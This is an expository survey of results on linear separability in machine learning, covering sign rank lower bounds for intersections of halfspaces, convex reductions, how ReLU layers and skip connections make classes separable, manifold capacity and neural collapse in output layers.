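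Some of the difficult classes are simple. In a finite projective plane, a system of N points and N lines, any two lines meet in exactly one point. The rules that test whether a point lies on a given line have VC dimension 2, but their sign rank is more than N^(1/4). *Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) shows that sign rank is bounded if the star number is, although the bound is doubly exponential. The star number is the largest m for which there are a rule and m inputs such that, for each input, another rule disagrees with the first on that input and agrees with it on the rest. Sign rank can also be bounded when the star number is not, since the rules that pick out single points have an unlimited star number and a sign rank of 3.

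### Intersections of two halfspaces

Proving that a particular class has a large sign rank is difficult. Frick, Hosseini and Vasileuski (2026) write in *A Z_2-Topological Framework for Sign-rank Lower Bounds* that the three established tools are the VC dimension, variants of Forster's method and the absence of large blocks of equal labels, and that all three need a table with a large random-looking part. They developed a topological method and tested it on a problem where each rule is a string of n bits that labels another string positive if the two differ in at most k places, negative if they differ in at least n − k, and not at all otherwise. For this problem 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, because the first 2k + 1 bits of the two strings mostly agree when the label is positive and mostly differ when it is negative. Frick and colleagues proved that no map can use many fewer than 2k dimensions.

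Intersections of two halfspaces were a more important open case. Fitting such an intersection to data is NP-hard, but a feature map into a moderate number of dimensions could still have led to a fast learner that returns some other kind of rule. In October 2026, Bun and Juvekar proved in *UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* that no such map exists. For halfspaces in d dimensions, the sign rank of the class of intersections is 2^Ω(d), meaning at least 2^(cd) for some constant c > 0 and all large d. A single halfspace needs only d + 1 dimensions. The result holds even when the coordinates and weights are integers with a number of digits proportional to d. For inputs of n bits, the bound is 2^Ω(√n).

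The best earlier result, from 2021, gave growth only slightly faster than any polynomial. The new theorem also settled a question from 1988 in communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something together. If one person holds the rule and the other the input, the number of bits they need to do better than guessing is the logarithm of the sign rank, up to a constant.

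The proof follows Forster in turning a question about dimension into one about margins. A map into r dimensions can always be rearranged to have an average margin, meaning an average of |w_c·φ(x)|, of at least 1/r. It is therefore enough to show that every map has an exponentially small average margin. The argument is easiest to follow with continuous inputs:

1. Let each input be a pair of unit vectors (x₁, x₂) in d dimensions and each rule another pair (y₁, y₂). The label is positive if x₁·y₁ and x₂·y₂ are both positive.
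2. Suppose some feature map f and weights g, of length 1, give f(x)·g(y) the right sign everywhere. Average f(x)·g(y) over all inputs and rules for which x₁·y₁ = s₁ and x₂·y₂ = s₂, and let H(s₁, s₂) be the result. All the numbers in each average have the same sign, so H is positive in one quadrant and negative in the other three, and the average size of H is the average margin.
3. Averaging over a high-dimensional sphere makes H very smooth. Near the origin, a polynomial of degree about d/2, the Taylor polynomial of H, matches it to within an exponentially small error.
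4. No polynomial can be positive in one quadrant and negative in the other three. Close to the origin, its terms of lowest degree dominate. If that degree is even, those terms take the same value at (s₁, s₂) and (−s₁, −s₂), but the positive quadrant and the one opposite need different signs. If it is odd, the values are opposite, but the two remaining quadrants need the same sign.
5. The Taylor polynomial must therefore be zero, which leaves H exponentially small near the origin. Two random unit vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so nearly all pairs (s₁, s₂) lie in that region, and the average margin is exponentially small.

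For a single halfspace the fourth step fails, as it should, because the polynomial s₁ has the right signs.

For classes on a finite grid, rounding a point on the sphere to the grid can change its label if the point is very close to a boundary, so Bun and Juvekar strengthened the argument to allow wrong signs near boundaries. They credit Daniely and colleagues with a similar use of averaging over the sphere in the work on convex surrogates with arbitrary feature maps. The margin bound holds in any number of dimensions, so it applies to kernels too.

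Bun and Juvekar asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for ideas on improving the 2021 result, and it produced complete proofs of an exponential gap. For inputs described by n bits, the model's proof showed that the sign rank is at least 2^(c·n^(1/4)) for some constant c > 0. Further exchanges with the model helped them understand and simplify the argument and improve the n^(1/4) in the exponent to √n, and they wrote the paper themselves. The exponent cannot improve further for this family, because polynomials give a map with 2^O(d) dimensions. It is unknown whether, for a fixed d, the sign rank stays finite as the grid becomes finer.

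### A faster algorithm without a linear map

Alman and colleagues had already shown in March 2026 that a learner can learn faster without using exact linear maps. Their algorithm learns intersections of two halfspaces in d dimensions in time 2^Õ(√d), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Any method that writes out the coordinates of an exact linear map needs time 2^Ω(d).

The standard approach had been to express the rule as the sign of a polynomial and use its monomials as features. Alexander Sherstov had proved that for intersections of two halfspaces the required degree can be proportional to the number of inputs, which rules out a fast algorithm based on this approach. Bun and Juvekar's theorem extends this negative result from monomials to every possible feature map.

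Alman and colleagues instead attack the credit assignment problem directly. They look for a region where one of the two halfspaces, say the first, almost always gives the same answer:

- If the first halfspace is almost always satisfied there, the labels in the region are almost all those of the second halfspace, and linear programming can learn it.
- If the first halfspace is almost always violated there, nearly every point in the region is negative.

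To find such a region, the algorithm draws a random vector g and takes either the points x where g·x is above a cutoff or those where it is below the negative of that cutoff. This works if g is closely enough aligned with the first halfspace's unknown weight vector. The required alignment is slightly more than d^(1/4) standard deviations above average, so about one draw in 2^Õ(√d) achieves it, and the algorithm keeps drawing new vectors. Enough points must also lie at a reasonable distance from the first hyperplane, which is guaranteed by a change of coordinates from Forster's proof of the lower bound on sign rank.

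Outside the region, the algorithm predicts the more common label. The combined rule is only barely better than guessing, because the region may contain as little as a 2^(−Õ(√d)) fraction of the points. Boosting, a standard method, then turns many such weak rules into an accurate one.

The comparison with linear maps is less clear for inputs of n bits. In that case the algorithm takes time 2^Õ(√n), and the lower bound on the sign rank is 2^Ω(√n), which doesn't rule out an exact map whose dimension is close to the algorithm's running time.

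### Other convex losses need as many dimensions

A learner could also keep convex optimization but drop the halfspaces. In *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces*, Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine (2024) studied all methods that turn each labelled example into a convex loss on r parameters, minimize the average loss and convert the result into a classifier. SVMs work this way. Such a method, or reduction, is exact if some choice of parameters has zero loss whenever a rule in the class fits the data perfectly.

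Any exact reduction of a finite class to a convex loss with r parameters that guarantees an error below 1/2 gives a feature map into r + 1 dimensions that makes every rule in the class a halfspace. A convex loss can therefore use at most one dimension fewer than the sign rank. Together with Bun and Juvekar's theorem, this means that an exact reduction for intersections of two halfspaces needs exponentially many parameters.

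Less is known about reductions that are not exact. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that the number of parameters must still be at least the VC dimension. It must also be at least the VC dimension of the class with rules and inputs swapped, minus one. The second bound can be exponentially larger than the first. For example, the class of 1,024 rules that each return a different bit of a 1,024-bit string has VC dimension at most 10, but any convex reduction of it needs at least 1,023 parameters.

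If the loss need not be convex, a single parameter is enough for any finite class of rules. Each rule is assigned its own point between 0 and 1, and each example gets a continuous loss that is 0 at the points of the rules that label it correctly and 1 at the points of the others. But the loss can then have a separate local minimum for every rule, and finding the right one may be no easier than trying the rules one by one.

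### Allowing some errors

Exact separation may be stricter than necessary, since learners tolerate some error. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore introduced approximate sign rank. For an error level ε, it is the smallest dimension of a feature map such that, for every rule in the class and every distribution of inputs, some halfspace disagrees with the rule with probability at most ε. The same map must work for every rule and distribution, but the halfspace may depend on both.

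Intersections of halfspaces no longer require exponentially many dimensions if an error of 1/3 is allowed. In Bun and Juvekar's family, an input consists of two d-dimensional vectors x₁ and x₂, and a point is positive if it lies in both a halfspace that depends only on x₁ and one that depends only on x₂. The map φ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂, 1), which has 2d + 1 dimensions, is enough to achieve this error. With these features, a linear classifier can represent three candidate rules, which are each of the two halfspaces alone and the rule that labels every point negative.

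At least two of the three candidates (the two halfspaces and the constant rule) are correct on every input. If the input satisfies both halfspaces, both correctly classify it as positive. If it violates exactly one, that halfspace and the constant rule are correct, and if it violates both, all three are. The three probabilities of being correct therefore add up to at least 2 under any distribution, so at least one candidate is correct at least two thirds of the time. The exact sign rank of the same family is 2^Ω(d).

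Bindua, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank*, examined how far this saving extends. For a fixed error level below 1/2, such as 1/3, and ignoring constant factors, the results are:

| Concept class | Exact sign rank | Approximate sign rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intersections in Bun and Juvekar's family | 2^Ω(d) | At most 2d + 1 |
| Parities on n bits | At least 2^(n/2) | Between n and n^O(√n) |
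| Hardest classes of VC dimension 2 on N inputs | Between √N/log N and √N | At least √N/log² N |
| Halfspaces with a fixed margin on d bits | d | At least √(d/log d) |

When n is large, the upper limit for parities is much smaller than the exact value, but still far too large to use. With all constants set to 1, it is about 2³¹⁵ dimensions for 1,000 bits, compared with 2⁵⁰⁰. For the hardest classes of VC dimension 2, tolerating errors barely reduces the number of dimensions. Approximate maps therefore make the universal recipe workable for some important classes, but not for every class that needs few examples.

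Random maps can need even fewer dimensions when there is a margin. Chornomaz and colleagues considered halfspaces with a margin of 1/3 on a sphere of any dimension. For a given distribution and rule, with probability at least 1 − δ, a random linear map into a number of dimensions proportional to log(1/(αδ)) leaves some halfspace with error at most α. This number does not depend on the original dimension. No fixed map can achieve this for every distribution at once, as the last row of the table shows for binary inputs.

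A small approximate sign rank also does not give a fast algorithm. Linear programming finds the separator when the map is exact, but with an approximate map the learner must find a halfspace that is right two thirds of the time on data that no halfspace fits perfectly, which is agnostic learning again. For intersections, the map only appends a 1 to the input, so Khot and Saket's hardness result still applies, even though a halfspace with error at most 1/3 always exists.

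## How hidden layers make classes separable

In a neural network, the hidden layers are the feature map. Each layer applies an affine map (the matrix and biases) and then a nonlinear activation function, and only the activation function can make inseparable classes separable.

### Affine maps change nothing

Suppose the affine map sends x to Mx + c, where M is an invertible matrix, and some w and b separate the classes before the map. Choose v so that Mᵀv = w, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. Then

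v·(Mx + c) + (b − v·c) = (Mᵀv)·x + b = w·x + b,

so after the map, the hyperplane with weights v and bias b − v·c gives every point its old score. Conversely, any separator v after the map yields a separator w = Mᵀv before it. Separable classes stay separable, and inseparable classes stay inseparable.

The argument also holds for linear maps into a space with more dimensions, as long as they keep different inputs different, because Mᵀv = w still has a solution. A linear map that merges inputs can destroy separability but cannot create it, because if v separates the outputs, Mᵀv already separates the inputs.

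### A ReLU layer for a disc and a ring

ReLU, a very common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a disc of radius 1 and, around it, a ring between radii 1.5 and 2. The convex hull of the ring contains the disc, so no line separates them. A layer of three ReLU units is enough to fix this:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ − 0.866x₂).

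The three weight vectors have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart, so the three numbers inside the ReLUs add up to zero. The sum of the positive ones, h₁ + h₂ + h₃, therefore equals the largest absolute value among the three. The weight vectors and their opposites make six directions spaced 60 degrees apart, and every point lies within 30 degrees of one of them. For a point at distance r from the center, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ is thus between r cos 30° = 0.866r and r.

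That sum is at most 1 on the disc and at least 1.299 on the ring, so the plane h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 1.15 separates them. For example, the disc point (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.393, 0), with sum 0.993, and the ring point (0, 1.5) becomes (0, 1.299, 0). In the original two dimensions, the boundary is a regular hexagon around the disc. Such a hexagon fits between the disc and the ring whenever the ring's inner radius is at least 16 percent larger than the disc's radius. Five evenly spaced units give a ten-sided boundary, which needs a gap of only about 5 percent.

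A similar idea works for any finite training set in which identical inputs have identical labels. Hajnal (2026), in *A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-Set Classification*, uses units that output 0 or 1 depending on which side of a hyperplane the input lies. The first layer has one unit for each pair of points with different labels, and the unit's hyperplane separates that pair. This layer maps each training point to a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner holds points from both classes. The second layer has one unit for each corner that holds positive points, and the unit outputs 1 only at that corner. All negative points therefore map to the origin and no positive point does, so a single hyperplane can separate the two classes.

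To separate one digit from the others in MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the first layer would need about 6,000 × 54,000 = 324 million units. Hajnal instead splits the data repeatedly with logistic regression until every piece contains only one class, which takes 11 to 51 first-layer units per digit. Training accuracy is 100 percent either way, but the method is not designed to do well on new images. The weights don't have to depend on the data. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) analyzes how two ReLU layers with random weights can separate two sets, with a probability that depends on the sets' distance, complexity and arrangement.

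### Measuring partial progress

Separability is all or nothing, which hides the contribution of any layer that only gets part of the way. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, therefore count how many points are in the way. Choose a target class A and a competing class B. Among all halfspaces that contain every point of A, find one that contains the fewest points of B, and call that number m. The measure is

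s(A, B) = 1 − m/|A|,

where |A| is the number of target points. It equals 1 exactly when the classes are separable and is negative when m exceeds |A|. For inseparable classes, it is always lower than the accuracy of the best linear classifier.

The value of s can depend on which class is the target. Suppose the disc and the ring contain the same number of points, spread evenly within each. If the ring is the target, any halfspace that contains it also contains the whole disc, so s is 0. If the disc is the target, a halfspace that contains it and whose edge touches it leaves out about 31 percent of the ring, so s is about 0.31. After the three ReLU units, s is 1 in both cases.

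A one-to-one affine map does not change s, because each halfspace before the map corresponds to one after it that contains the same points. An activation function can raise s, or lower it by letting excluded points back in. Wei and colleagues give a condition that guarantees an increase. They bound how far the activation can move each point perpendicular to the old boundary. If these bounds ensure that all the excluded points stay beyond the target class and that k more competing points join them, s rises by at least k/|A|.

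They tested this on 18,360 combinations of data, scaling, shift and activation function, all starting at s = 0.6. The activation functions were ReLU and two smooth variants, GELU and SiLU, which dip slightly below zero for negative inputs. The condition held in 8,202 cases, and in all of them the gain was at least as large as the theorem guarantees. Since the theorem is proven, this mainly checks the calculations. It is more informative that the condition held in fewer than half of the cases, because this means it often can't be used to tell whether a layer helps.

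The affine map can also prepare the data so that the activation is sure to help. One of the paper's constructions uses pairs of units that compute g and −g, where g is an affine function. Their outputs sum to zero before the activation, but afterwards they sum to ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g) = |g|, which grows with distance from the hyperplane g = 0. If the competing points in the way lie close to that hyperplane and all the target points lie far from it, |g| separates the two groups. In 600 tests on data built to fit this pattern, s rose from between 0.6 and 0.9 to exactly 1.

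The trained network is a small Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them in 12 successive blocks, each containing an affine map followed by GELU. The training set, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 classes. The table shows the number of classes for which a search found a hyperplane separating that class from all the others, before and after GELU. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

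| Training | Block 1 | Block 2 | Blocks 3–12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 → 65 | 8 → 99 | 16–47 → 101–111 |
| 20 epochs | 6 → 177 | 174 → 177 | 177 → 177 |
| 200 epochs | 7 → 177 | 173 → 177 | 177 → 177 |

In the trained network, nearly all of the increase happens at the first GELU, where the count rises from 6 to 177. The search can miss separators that exist, so some of this jump may occur only because separators are easier to find after GELU. The counts cover only training images.

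### Two linked rings

The layer for the disc and the ring has three units for two inputs. Without the extra unit, no number of ReLU layers would have been enough. This follows from a theorem that Ren and Lim (2026) prove for linked shapes in any dimension in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*. Their main example is the Hopf link, a pair of interlocking rings in three dimensions, which no network of ReLU layers with three units each can make linearly separable, however many layers it has.

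The proof tracks the linking number, which counts, with a sign, how often one closed curve passes through the other. For the two rings it is 1 or −1. It cannot change while the curves move and bend continuously, as long as they never touch each other. The argument has four steps:

1. Separable curves have linking number zero. If a plane lies between them, each can shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other.
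2. An invertible affine map preserves the linking number, except perhaps for its sign.
3. ReLU preserves it too. Let every point x move in a straight line to ReLU(x). Two points on different rings differ in some coordinate, and ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the smaller coordinate stays smaller until the last moment. The rings can therefore touch only at the very end. If they do, two points with different labels have the same representation, and no later layer can tell them apart.
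4. An affine map that is not invertible flattens space along some direction. Sliding one ring in that direction does not change its flattened image. If the flattened rings did not touch, the ring could slide as far as we like without hitting the other, until a plane fitted between them. The linking number would then be zero, which is false. So the flattened rings do touch, and again no later layer can separate them.

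The linking number therefore never reaches zero unless the rings collide. The third step requires only that ReLU preserves order, so the theorem also covers other monotonic activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh. In the plane, a point and a circle around it are linked in the same sense, so two units per layer cannot separate the disc from the ring.

### Folding, skip connections and extra width

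The obstacle disappears if a layer can fold space. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, and with one of these ReLU can compute an absolute value:

|x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x).

Place the rings at (cos t, sin t, 0) and (0, 1 + cos s, sin s), with t and s running from 0 to 2π. Replace the second coordinate by its absolute value, subtract the result from 1, and take absolute values of all three coordinates. The rings become

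(|cos t|, 1 − |sin t|, 0) and (0, |cos s|, |sin s|).

Since |cos t| + |sin t| is never less than 1, the first coordinate minus the second and third coordinates is at least 0 on the first ring and at most −1 on the second. The plane where this difference equals −1/2 separates the rings.

GELU and SiLU can fold without a skip connection because they fall before they rise. Ren and Lim also show that attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, can approximate a fold. Adding a fourth unit per layer also lets the network separate the rings, because ReLU networks with one more unit per layer than there are inputs can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, including one that is near 0 on one ring and near 1 on the other.

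In their experiments, networks with three units per layer classified 6,000 points from two slightly thickened rings. Over 30 runs at each depth, plain ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8 percent accuracy on held-out points. With skip connections, the best run reached 100 percent at every depth from three to eight layers, and GELU networks reached 100 percent at some depths. The theorem rules out perfect separation of the rings but does not explain why the plain ReLU networks' best accuracy was near 93 percent rather than 99.9. Training difficulties probably account for much of the gap, since these networks' average accuracy fell from 84 percent with three layers to 50 percent with twenty.

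Extra width also helps less in practice than in theory. In theory, eight units per layer remove the topological obstacle to separating ten pairs of linked spheres in seven dimensions. In practice, average accuracy was 86.7 percent with eight units, slightly lower than the 87.9 percent with seven. It reached 95.4 percent with 14 units and 99.6 percent with 35.

### Are real classes linked?

Ren and Lim looked for links in CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They projected the images from 3,072 dimensions to three, connected neighboring images of the same class into loops, and computed the linking numbers of loops from different classes. They found that 27 of the 45 pairs of classes were linked in more than 70 percent of runs.

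They then trained eight-layer image classifiers without skip connections. On deer against dogs, a linked pair, networks with three activation functions that can fold reached 90.1 to 90.8 percent accuracy, and networks with four that cannot reached 87.4 to 89.6 percent. On frogs against ships, which were rarely linked, the two groups were almost equal. Adding skip connections removed the difference for the linked pair, as the theory predicts. For birds against deer, GELU's advantage over ReLU was 6.5 percentage points on the test images closest to a detected link and 0.8 points on those farthest away. The closest group had only 31 images, so the 6.5-point advantage amounts to about two images.

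Ren and Lim describe this evidence as correlational, and the projection is another reason for caution. Loops that are linked in three dimensions can be pulled apart in four or more. In the full space of 3,072 dimensions, two classes can have a linking number only if their own dimensions add up to 3,071, and natural images probably vary in far fewer ways than that. Links in the projection may only indicate pairs of classes that lie close together and are hard to tell apart for other reasons.

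### Manifold capacity

A network that recognizes many objects has to support many different divisions of them. SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky developed a measure of this, called manifold capacity, in 2018. An object manifold is the set of all representations of one object, such as a layer's responses to every photograph of a dog. Suppose a layer has N neurons and represents P objects, and each manifold is randomly labeled +1 or −1, with all its points sharing the label. When N and P are large, the two classes are almost always linearly separable if P/N is below a critical value, the capacity, and almost never if it is above.

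If every object is a single point, the capacity is 2 objects per neuron, as in Cover's count of separable labellings. The capacity is lower for objects that take up more room. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) gives two reference cases. The capacity is 2/M for objects that are random groups of M points each, and 1/(D + ½) for objects that each fill a randomly oriented subspace with D dimensions. A layer with 1,000 neurons can therefore handle about 2,000 points, but only about 49 objects that fill 20 dimensions each.

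For real objects, the capacity depends mainly on an effective radius and an effective dimension. Both come from the points that determine the separating hyperplane, much like support vectors. Cohen and colleagues measured them in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Early layers had an effective dimension of more than 80, but the final feature layer had one of only about 20. The radius shrank from more than 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8. At the pixels, the capacity was no better than for random groups of points, and in the last layers it was about ten times higher. The same network with random weights improved very little, so the gain comes from training, not the architecture.

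The 2018 theory assumes that the positions and orientations of different objects are unrelated, an assumption Cohen and colleagues had to relax for real data. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), such assumptions led to crude approximations in earlier applications. A newer version, GLUE, works directly with the measured objects and the divisions of interest. It finds how many neurons are needed to separate the objects, and the capacity is the number of objects divided by that number of neurons.

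The measure originated in neuroscience, where the untangling hypothesis holds that the brain turns tangled sensory input into representations that are easier to separate linearly. Capacity suits brain recordings because it does not depend on an ideal decoder with access to every neuron. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* (2026) explains that when capacity is higher, a downstream neuron can tell the objects apart using input from fewer upstream neurons. The paper uses GLUE to study how learning changes the representation of smells. *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy* (2026) applies manifold geometry to the auditory cortex and reports that one type of neuron in its fifth layer maintains that geometry in background noise.

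Brains can also separate classes by adding dimensions. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* (2025) found that neurons in the macaque visual area V2 represent contours in a three-dimensional space where the contours' orientations are not linearly separable. The same neurons expand this into a seven-dimensional representation that makes the orientations linearly separable. This is consistent with the falling dimension in AlexNet, which is the dimension of each object's representation, not of the space the objects share. Separation becomes easier when each object's representation has fewer dimensions and when the shared space has more.

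Applications to language models are more recent. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks capacity over time as a model reasons, instead of from layer to layer.

### Does every layer contribute equally?

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured the separation fuzziness of the data at each layer. This measure compares the spread within classes to the spread between class averages, so lower values mean tighter, better separated classes. In trained image classifiers, each layer multiplied the fuzziness by about the same factor. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the factor was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers.

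Training produces this pattern. Early on, the lower layers reduce fuzziness faster than the upper layers, which catch up later. More layers are not always better, since the 20-layer networks ended with higher fuzziness than the eight-layer ones.

Later work found that the law often fails. Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, call it brittle and note that as many networks deviate from it as follow it. They varied the strength of the nonlinearity and the amount of training noise, which comes from sources such as wrong labels, small batches and high learning rates. Most of the separation happened in the last layers when nonlinearity was strong and noise was low, and it shifted to the first layers when nonlinearity was weak and noise was high. Test accuracy was highest when all layers contributed equally to the separation, which suggests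 that adding noise could help when the last layers contribute too much.

In *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derived from a theory of trained networks that, without activation functions, each layer reduces the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them by the same factor. Together, L layers of width N multiply this ratio by about exp(−rL/N), where r depends on the data and, for wide networks, on L/N. Doubling both the depth and the width therefore leaves the total reduction almost unchanged. The derivation requires input data with a special symmetry between classes and between examples, and Gawade and colleagues state that the law does not hold for general sampled data.

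This result also shows that fuzziness and linear separability are different things. Every layer of such a network is an affine map, so the network cannot make linearly inseparable classes separable, yet fuzziness falls from layer to layer. Separable classes can also be very fuzzy. For example, if one class is spread evenly along the line x₂ = x₁ for x₁ between 0 and 10, and the other class is a copy shifted up by 0.2, a line separates them perfectly, but their fuzziness is about 830.

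Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that pushing classes too far apart can lead to overfitting, because features that generalize well to new data require some entanglement between classes.

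## What training does to the linear output layer

### Softmax and its flat boundaries

The output layer of a network with K classes has a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class. For a final representation h, it computes the scores z_k = w_k·h + b_k, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), with j running over all the classes.

Only the differences between scores matter, so we can shift the scores to sum to zero. Beggas (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* that the direction of the resulting vector determines the ranking of the classes, and its length determines the confidence. Doubling the scores from (2, −1, −1) to (4, −2, −2) raises the probability of the first class from 91 percent to 99.5 percent.

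Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_c for an example of class c. With two classes, this is the logistic loss applied to the difference between the two scores.

The network predicts class c when, for every other class j,

(w_c − w_j)·h + b_c − b_j > 0.

Each of these K − 1 conditions defines a halfspace, so the region where class c has the highest score is an intersection of halfspaces, which is convex and has flat sides. If the layer assigns two representations to class c, it also assigns every point on the line segment between them to class c.

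An intersection of even two halfspaces is hard to fit because an example outside it violates at least one of the two inequalities, but its label doesn't specify which. Fitting a linear output layer with K classes avoids this problem because each example must satisfy all K − 1 inequalities for its class. These inequalities are linear in the weights, so a linear program can decide whether some output layer classifies every representation correctly.

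### Why the last layer is linear

The hidden layers already supply the flexibility, so a more complicated output layer would add little. A linear output layer also makes the loss convex in its weights and biases when the earlier layers are frozen. Along any line in the space of scores, the second derivative of the cross-entropy is the variance of the components of the line's direction, weighted by the predicted class probabilities p_k. A variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in the scores, and it is also convex in the weights and biases because the scores are linear in them. Gradient descent on the output layer alone therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training all the layers together is not a convex problem.

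Scoring also takes little computation. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 numbers in its final representation, so with 1,000 classes its output layer needs about two million multiplications, out of roughly four billion for the whole network.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the training error has reached zero. They trained three types of image classifier on seven data sets and found four changes that occur together, which they named neural collapse:

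1. The representations of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common average, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
3. The weight vector of each class lines up with its mean.
4. The network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the representation.

The second change fixes the angles exactly. Let m₁, …, m_K be the centered means, scaled to length 1. They sum to zero, and all pairs have the same dot product a, so

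0 = ‖Σm_k‖² = K + K(K − 1)a, which gives a = −1/(K − 1).

This dot product is the cosine of the angle between two class means. No K vectors can all be separated by larger angles, because ‖Σm_k‖² is never negative, so the average dot product cannot be lower. The means form a regular simplex, which generalizes the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron. The angle is 180 degrees for two classes, 96.4 for ten and 90.06 for a thousand.

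For three classes, the means are (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2) in suitable coordinates, 120 degrees apart. Suppose each weight vector is s times its class mean and the biases are zero. A representation at the first mean then gets the scores s, −s/2 and −s/2, so the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + 2exp(−1.5s)), or 91 percent for s = 2. The three decision regions are 120-degree wedges, and each mean lies on the center line of its wedge, 0.87 from each edge.

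The fourth change follows from the second and third. The squared distance from h to a class mean is

‖h − m_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·m_k + ‖m_k‖².

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the means have equal lengths. The class with the nearest mean therefore has the largest h·m_k, and also the highest score.

Perfect separation does not require collapsed representations. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) point out in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that a network without them can have the same decision boundaries as a network with them.

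### Where the simplex comes from

In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) explained collapse with a model that leaves out the earlier layers. A large network can place its training examples almost anywhere in the final representation space, so the model treats each representation as a free variable and optimizes it together with the output weights.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) defines its objective as the average cross-entropy plus small penalties on the squared lengths of the representations, weights and biases. The penalties stand in for weight decay, a standard addition to the loss that keeps a network's weights small.

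The first part of collapse follows from convexity. For fixed output weights, the loss plus the penalty is a strictly convex function of h. Replacing every h in a class with the class average therefore lowers the objective, unless they are already equal.

The angles are easiest to derive when each class k has a single vector m_k of length 1 as both its weight vector and its representation, and all scores are multiplied by s. The loss for class k then grows with the sum of exp(s m_j·m_k) over the other classes j. For a given average dot product, this sum is smallest when all the dot products are equal. The average is lowest when the vectors sum to zero. The simplex satisfies both conditions.

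The penalties, not the loss, align the weights with the means. In the three-class example, we could multiply the first coordinate of every representation by ten and divide the first coordinate of every weight vector by ten. The scores, and therefore the loss, would stay the same, but the angles between the means would become about 170, 170 and 20 degrees. The penalties rule this out, because matched weights and representations produce the same scores with the least total squared length.

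Zhu and colleagues proved that every global minimum has the collapsed form if every class has the same number of examples and the representation has at least K dimensions. With more than K dimensions, every local minimum is also global, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely reaches collapse. In an unpenalized linear model, the optimizer affects which separator the model approaches during training, but here the penalties determine the geometry. In experiments with ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, stochastic gradient descent, Adam and a second-order method all led to collapse.

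Treating the representations as free variables is a strong simplification, but *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites later theorems that cover wide networks trained with weight decay, as well as deep regularized ResNets and transformers.

In practice, training often stops well short of the limit. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective number of dimensions that the class means occupy after ordinary cross-entropy training, and found 8.6 out of a possible 9 for ten classes but only 57 out of 99 for a hundred. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* rejects the collapse hypothesis for both trained networks and the visual cortex. It seems safer to regard collapse as the direction of late training than as a state that most networks reach.

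### Output layers that never train

A simplex works equally well in any orientation, and the earlier layers can learn to match whichever one the output layer has. In principle, the output weights can therefore be fixed before training without making the classifier worse. Zhu and colleagues did this with ResNet18 and also reduced the representation to K dimensions. Together, these changes cut memory use by more than 20 percent without reducing accuracy on new images. In the comparison by Koromilas and colleagues, a fixed simplex and a trained output layer both reached 75.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

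### When the classes form another shape

Unequal class sizes distort the simplex. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) used a similar model to predict that when the imbalance is severe enough, the weight vectors of the rare classes merge, so the output layer can no longer distinguish those classes. They confirmed this effect in experiments and called it Minority Collapse.

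Keeping the weight vectors apart may not be enough to solve this. Koromilas and colleagues trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the rarest class had one hundredth as many images as the most common one. Accuracy was 70.2 percent with cross-entropy, 71.3 percent with a fixed simplex, and 76.3 percent with NONL, a loss they designed to produce collapse. NONL scales all weight vectors and representations to length 1.

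A simplex is also impossible if there are too many classes, because K corners need K − 1 dimensions. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a d-dimensional representation has between d + 2 and 2d classes. If all vectors have length 1, there are no biases and the scale of the scores grows without limit, the best arrangement maximizes the smallest distance between any one class vector and the convex hull of the others.

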